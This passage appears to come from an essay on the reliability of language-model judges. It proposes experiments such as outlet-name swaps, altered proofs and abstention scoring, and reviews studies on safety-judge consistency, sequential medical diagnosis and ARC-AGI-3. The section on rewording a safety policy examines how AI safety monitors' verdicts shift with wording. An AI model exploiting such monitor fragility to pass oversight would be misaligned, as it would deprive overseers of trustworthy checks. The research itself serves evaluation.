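| Handling uncertainty | Judges decide too early or ask for useless information, and newer ones do no better. | Newer judges ask for the facts that could change the verdict, then stop. |
| Tracking causes when surface cues change | Verdicts follow wording and style, and miss changes that should reverse them. | Verdicts change with the facts that matter and otherwise stay the same. |
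| Coping when familiar correlations break | Accuracy collapses whenever the usual signs of quality mislead, even after training on other such cases. | Accuracy recovers with training or a chance to check, including on new kinds of misleading sign. |
| Withholding a verdict when that is right | Judges abstain about as often on questions they could settle as on those they couldn't. | Judges abstain mostly on the questions they couldn't settle. |

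One reliable judge would refute the claim that no language model can judge reliably, but no number of failures can refute the claim that some later model will. People who expect better training to remove the errors therefore need to say in advance how good a judge should become, and by when.

### Designing the tests

To test how a judge handles uncertainty, researchers could have it decide appeals against student grades. Each file would contain a summary and ten sealed documents, one of which settles the case, and the judge would lose a point for each document it opened. If judge models found the deciding document as quickly as experienced examiners on unfamiliar kinds of appeal, that would be evidence against a fundamental limit. Evidence for one would be several generations of models that kept deciding too early despite training on such files. The nearest existing evidence comes from medicine,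 where Microsoft had a system work through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests.

Altered proofs would test whether a judge's verdicts depend on a proof's logic or on its wording. Researchers would make two versions of a correct proof, one with a single sign changed so that the argument fails, and one with every sentence reworded but the logic intact. The judge's score is the percentage of its verdicts that change after the error minus the percentage that change after the rewording. A judge that changes 90% of its verdicts after the error and 5% after the rewording scores 85, while one that changes 30% after each scores 0. High scores in branches of mathematics with few graded proofs to learn from would count against a fundamental limit. If scores stayed low while the same models got much better at solving the problems, that would count against the view that the limit is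 fixable. In the closest published experiment, researchers reworded a safety policy instead of a proof.

A test of whether a judge can withhold judgment needs questions it can settle and matching ones with the deciding evidence removed. Wrong verdicts should lose points, to discourage guessing. Some of the unanswerable questions should be about famous people and events, because models already tend to decline when a name is unfamiliar. If abstentions still fell mainly on the unanswerable questions, critics would have to give up the claim that "I'm not sure" never reflects an internal signal. Optimists would have to explain the result if judges kept guessing even after training under this scoring rule.

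Kalai and colleagues' experiment with factual questions is the closest evidence on whether models can withhold judgment. The models abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but they still guessed too often. People who think the problem is fixable can cite the first result, and people who think it is fundamental can cite the second.

### Swapping the names of news outlets

Reliable outlets usually publish better articles, so a test on ordinary articles can't show whether a judge relies on the outlet's name or the article's quality. The PNAS study had this problem. Researchers could separate the two by swapping the names on articles from reliable and unreliable outlets.

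Researchers would need about 200 sound and 200 flawed articles. Fact-checkers should label each article separately, since reliable outlets make mistakes and unreliable ones often print accurate stories. All the articles should date from after the models' training, and the researchers should remove bylines and other clues to the publisher. The judge then sees each article twice, once under a reliable outlet's name and once under an unreliable one's, and says each time whether the main claims are accurate.

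The judge also needs a way to check the article's claims. An open web search would lead to the original article and reveal its true publisher, so the researchers should supply a fixed folder of documents, such as court records and official statistics. Without the folder, a judge might rely on the publisher's name only because it had no better evidence.

Suppose two judges accept these shares of the articles:

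| Article and name | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound article, reliable name | 90% | 95% |
| Sound article, unreliable name | 40% | 85% |
| Flawed article, reliable name | 70% | 25% |
| Flawed article, unreliable name | 20% | 15% |

The name effect is the average change in acceptance rate when only the name changes. For judge A it is (50 + 50)/2 = 50 percentage points, and for judge B it is 10. The content effect is the average difference in acceptance rate between sound and flawed articles under the same name. It is 20 points for A and 70 for B.

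On articles whose names match their quality, judge A is right 85% of the time and judge B 90%, so they would look similar on an ordinary test. On mismatched articles, A is right 35% of the time and B 80%. With 400 articles, the standard error of the name effect would be at most about 3.5 points, which is small enough to distinguish the two judges easily.

An outlet's reputation is evidence, so judges aren't always wrong to follow the name. The researchers should repeat the experiment, but tell the judges that a coin toss decided which name went on each article. The name would then carry no information, so any effect it still had would be an error.

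Professional fact-checkers and ordinary readers should judge the same articles with the same folder and the same warning. Each person should see each article under only one name, because they would remember it the second time. A model can judge both versions in separate calls.

If a model ignored the names after the warning and separated sound from flawed articles as well as the fact-checkers did, it would be hard to argue that models can only recall reputations. Before treating the opposite result as evidence of a fundamental limit, researchers would have to train judges on swapped names and then test them on a different misleading sign, such as false academic titles. If training removed the name effect but the titles still misled the judges, they would have learned only to ignore names, rather than to check articles more generally. If the names influenced the fact-checkers as much as the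 models, the weakness would not be unique to language models.

Liao and Cao changed names, and Khan and colleagues gave an instruction to ignore the source. These studies cover parts of this experiment, but neither shows how people would have done with the same material.

### Rewording a safety policy

Safety judges read a written policy and a record of what an AI agent did, then call the agent's behaviour safe or unsafe. Weng, Feng and Xie tested such judges in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (May 2026) by changing the policy while keeping the record the same. Some rewrites altered only the grammar, swapped "must not" for "is prohibited from", or moved the exceptions to the front. Three people had to agree that each of these meant the same as the original. Weng and colleagues also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change some verdicts.

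Weng and colleagues tested four small models of the kind companies use for cheap monitoring, and one leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They repeated identical prompts to get a background rate to subtract, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did in their study of rewording.

| Judge | Verdicts that changed with an identical prompt | Extra changes after an equivalent rewording | Verdicts that changed from strict to lenient |
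|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Moving the exceptions caused the most extra changes for three of the small models, and caused 9.1% extra changes for DeepSeek. Gemini returned unreadable output for many of the reworded policies, and counting those outputs as changes would raise its figure to 26.6%.

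In Weng and colleagues' data, every judge changed at least three times as many readable verdicts when the policy became more lenient as after any equivalent rewording. Of the 516 changes under the lenient policy, all but one went from unsafe to safe, as expected. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that judges react to real and cosmetic changes "with comparable strength". The judges evidently respond to the policy's content, though the small ones also react to its layout.

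The leading model showed no extra sensitivity to wording. Weng and colleagues still class it as fragile, mainly because 31% of its changed verdicts came on clear cases after a rewording that kept the meaning. But random inconsistency would produce about the same figure. Three of the five kinds of rewording in this calculation kept the meaning, and half of the cases were clear if this model's sample had the same mix as the main one. If the changes were scattered randomly, 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of them would therefore fall in this group. A judge that could identify the doubtful cases would change its verdicts mostly on those. The result therefore suggests that the model is poor at monitoring itself, but not that its verdicts depend on wording.

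This is some evidence that sensitivity to wording is fixable, although it comes from one leading model and mostly from one short policy. It also doesn't show whether the verdicts were right. In one case, an agent correctly refused an illegal request. A judge called the refusal unsafe four times in a row, then called it safe when the researchers moved an irrelevant exception. The rewording seems to have corrected the verdict. The judge was unreliable either way, but a measure of consistency counts a correction the same as a new mistake.

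### Diagnosis by asking questions

Most judging tests give the model all the information at once. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) instead introduced a benchmark that turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. A doctor or an AI system starts with a short description and decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to give a diagnosis. Microsoft published results on these cases in *Science* in October 2026.

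Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, runs a language model in several roles, some of which propose diagnoses while others look for weaknesses in them or choose the next question. It was right in 83% of the cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference works and the internet. Antipov (2026), in *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов*, reports that GPT-5 without the assigned roles was right in 78.9%. So about nine tenths of the gap between MAI-DxO and the physicians came from the language model and the rest from the system around it. MAI-DxO scored 80.3% on 325 cases from emergency departments, compared with 46.8% for the physicians.

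The cost of the tests is some evidence of how well the system chose its questions. With no spending limit, it ordered tests worth an average of $5,431 per case, more than the physicians' $4,725. When the developers made it watch its spending, the cost fell to $1,303, while accuracy fell only to 79.6%. So it didn't need to order every available test to reach the right answer. This is the kind of information-seeking that Quattrociocchi and colleagues want to test, and a system built on a language model did it well.

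The comparison with physicians is less informative. They were generalists working alone, while hospitals usually bring in specialists for cases this hard. The system also didn't examine anyone. It read text in which someone had already described what the patient felt and the doctor saw. Quattrociocchi's imaginary doctor, who has read millions of reports but never encountered a body, would have the same advantage.

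Antipov also points out that every patient in the difficult set had a disease. A system that always finds something wrong would not score lower for it, so the study provides little evidence about whether the system can withhold a verdict. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), Microsoft plans to test the system with patients at a Boston hospital and compare its assessments with those of physicians working independently.

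A correct final diagnosis can also hide poor handling of uncertainty. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study of 21 general-purpose models on 29 cases. The models named the right disease more than 90% of the time once they had the full case, but did poorly at listing the plausible alternatives earlier. M3 Global Research, summarising what appears to be the same study, reports that the models tended to settle on one diagnosis too soon. An examiner who decides on a grade after the first page can have a similar problem, even if the grade is usually right.

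Other results from 2026 are more encouraging. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports on an emergency-room study in which an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases where information was limited, compared with 55% for physicians.

### Why error curves are hard to extrapolate

None of these studies shows where improvement will end. Plotting judges' errors against the computing power used to train them and extending the curve may not show it either, because two curves can agree closely over the measured range and then separate.

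Let C be computing power relative to a baseline. Suppose one judge's error rate is 0.30 × C^(−0.2), which approaches zero as C grows, and another's is 0.05 + 0.25 × C^(−0.3), which never falls below 5%.

| Compute C | Error without a floor | Error with a 5% floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 0.189 | 0.175 |
| 100 | 0.119 | 0.113 |
| 1,000 | 0.075 | 0.081 |
| 10,000 | 0.048 | 0.066 |
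| 100,000 | 0.030 | 0.058 |

At 100 times the baseline, the judge that will eventually stop improving is ahead by 0.7 percentage points, and researchers would need more than 9,000 test items to tell the judges apart at twice the standard error. At 100,000 times the baseline, about 200 items would be enough. In practice, researchers also have to estimate the constants from the same data, which makes the early points even less informative.

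Wrong reference labels can also create a floor in measured error, as disagreement among the human raters did on MT-Bench. If 5% of pass-or-fail labels are wrong, independently of the judge's own mistakes, the first judge's measured error becomes 0.05 + 0.27 × C^(−0.2). This levels off at 5% even though the judge's true error still approaches zero.

Even a real floor applies only to the method that produced the curve. For example, GPT-OSS-20B's bias on one mathematics problem largely disappeared when the model compared several solutions at once. To call a floor fundamental, researchers would have to find it again after changing the training, giving the judge tools and trying other network designs. A floor that survived all of this would not prove a fundamental limit, but it would be much stronger evidence of one than a single flat curve.

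### From under 1% to 70% on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a recent example of an apparent limit that didn't last. It is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games with no stated rules or goal, so the player has to work out by experimenting what each action does and what counts as winning. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* reported that people could solve all the games and the leading models scored under 1%.

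GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% in November, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The March scores were therefore not a permanent limit.

Part of the limit on ARC-AGI-3 scores came from the software around the models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better in July when this software kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed it as it grew long. On one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six with the two settings changed. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports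 that Astra's score likewise rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% this way. A judge model that loses its earlier notes between the pages of a long proof might look incapable for the same reason.

The result bears on the claim that language models rely on correlations and can't reason about causes, because a player has to learn what its actions do in a game it hasn't seen before. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, is impressed that Astra wrote compact symbolic descriptions of the games and used them to plan. In one game it recorded the lengths of the moving parts and what each control did. He thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and expects such models to do best where their answers are easy to verify.

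His reservation matters for judge models. A game responds to every move, so a player with a wrong theory soon finds out. A judge gets no such response from an essay, or from a news article unless it has something to check the article against. Developers also knew the format by September and may have prepared for it. ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that language models can work out unfamiliar rules when they can experiment, but not that they will notice an unfamiliar kind of mistake in a text they can only read.

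### What behaviour can't settle

A test can include only the kinds of cases that its designers thought of. A judge that passes every name-swap test might still be fooled by forged court records. Better tests reduce this risk for both models and people, but past results can't guarantee a correct verdict on a new kind of deception.

Researchers also can't identify the process behind a verdict from behaviour alone. If Ben passed a test full of invented references, he might have started looking references up, or he might have learned subtler signs of forgery. Such tests can rule out shortcuts one at a time, and looking inside a model can narrow the possibilities further.

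Quattrociocchi and colleagues call it "a category error" to evaluate only what a model generates, and want evidence about the whole process that produces it. Suppose a judge passed all four of their tests, and researchers also found an internal state that tracked whether a statement was true and controlled the verdict. Some philosophers would call that state a belief. Others would refuse because nothing is at stake for the model, even if they agreed with the first group on every measurement. The measurements also wouldn't settle who should be responsible for a wrong verdict.
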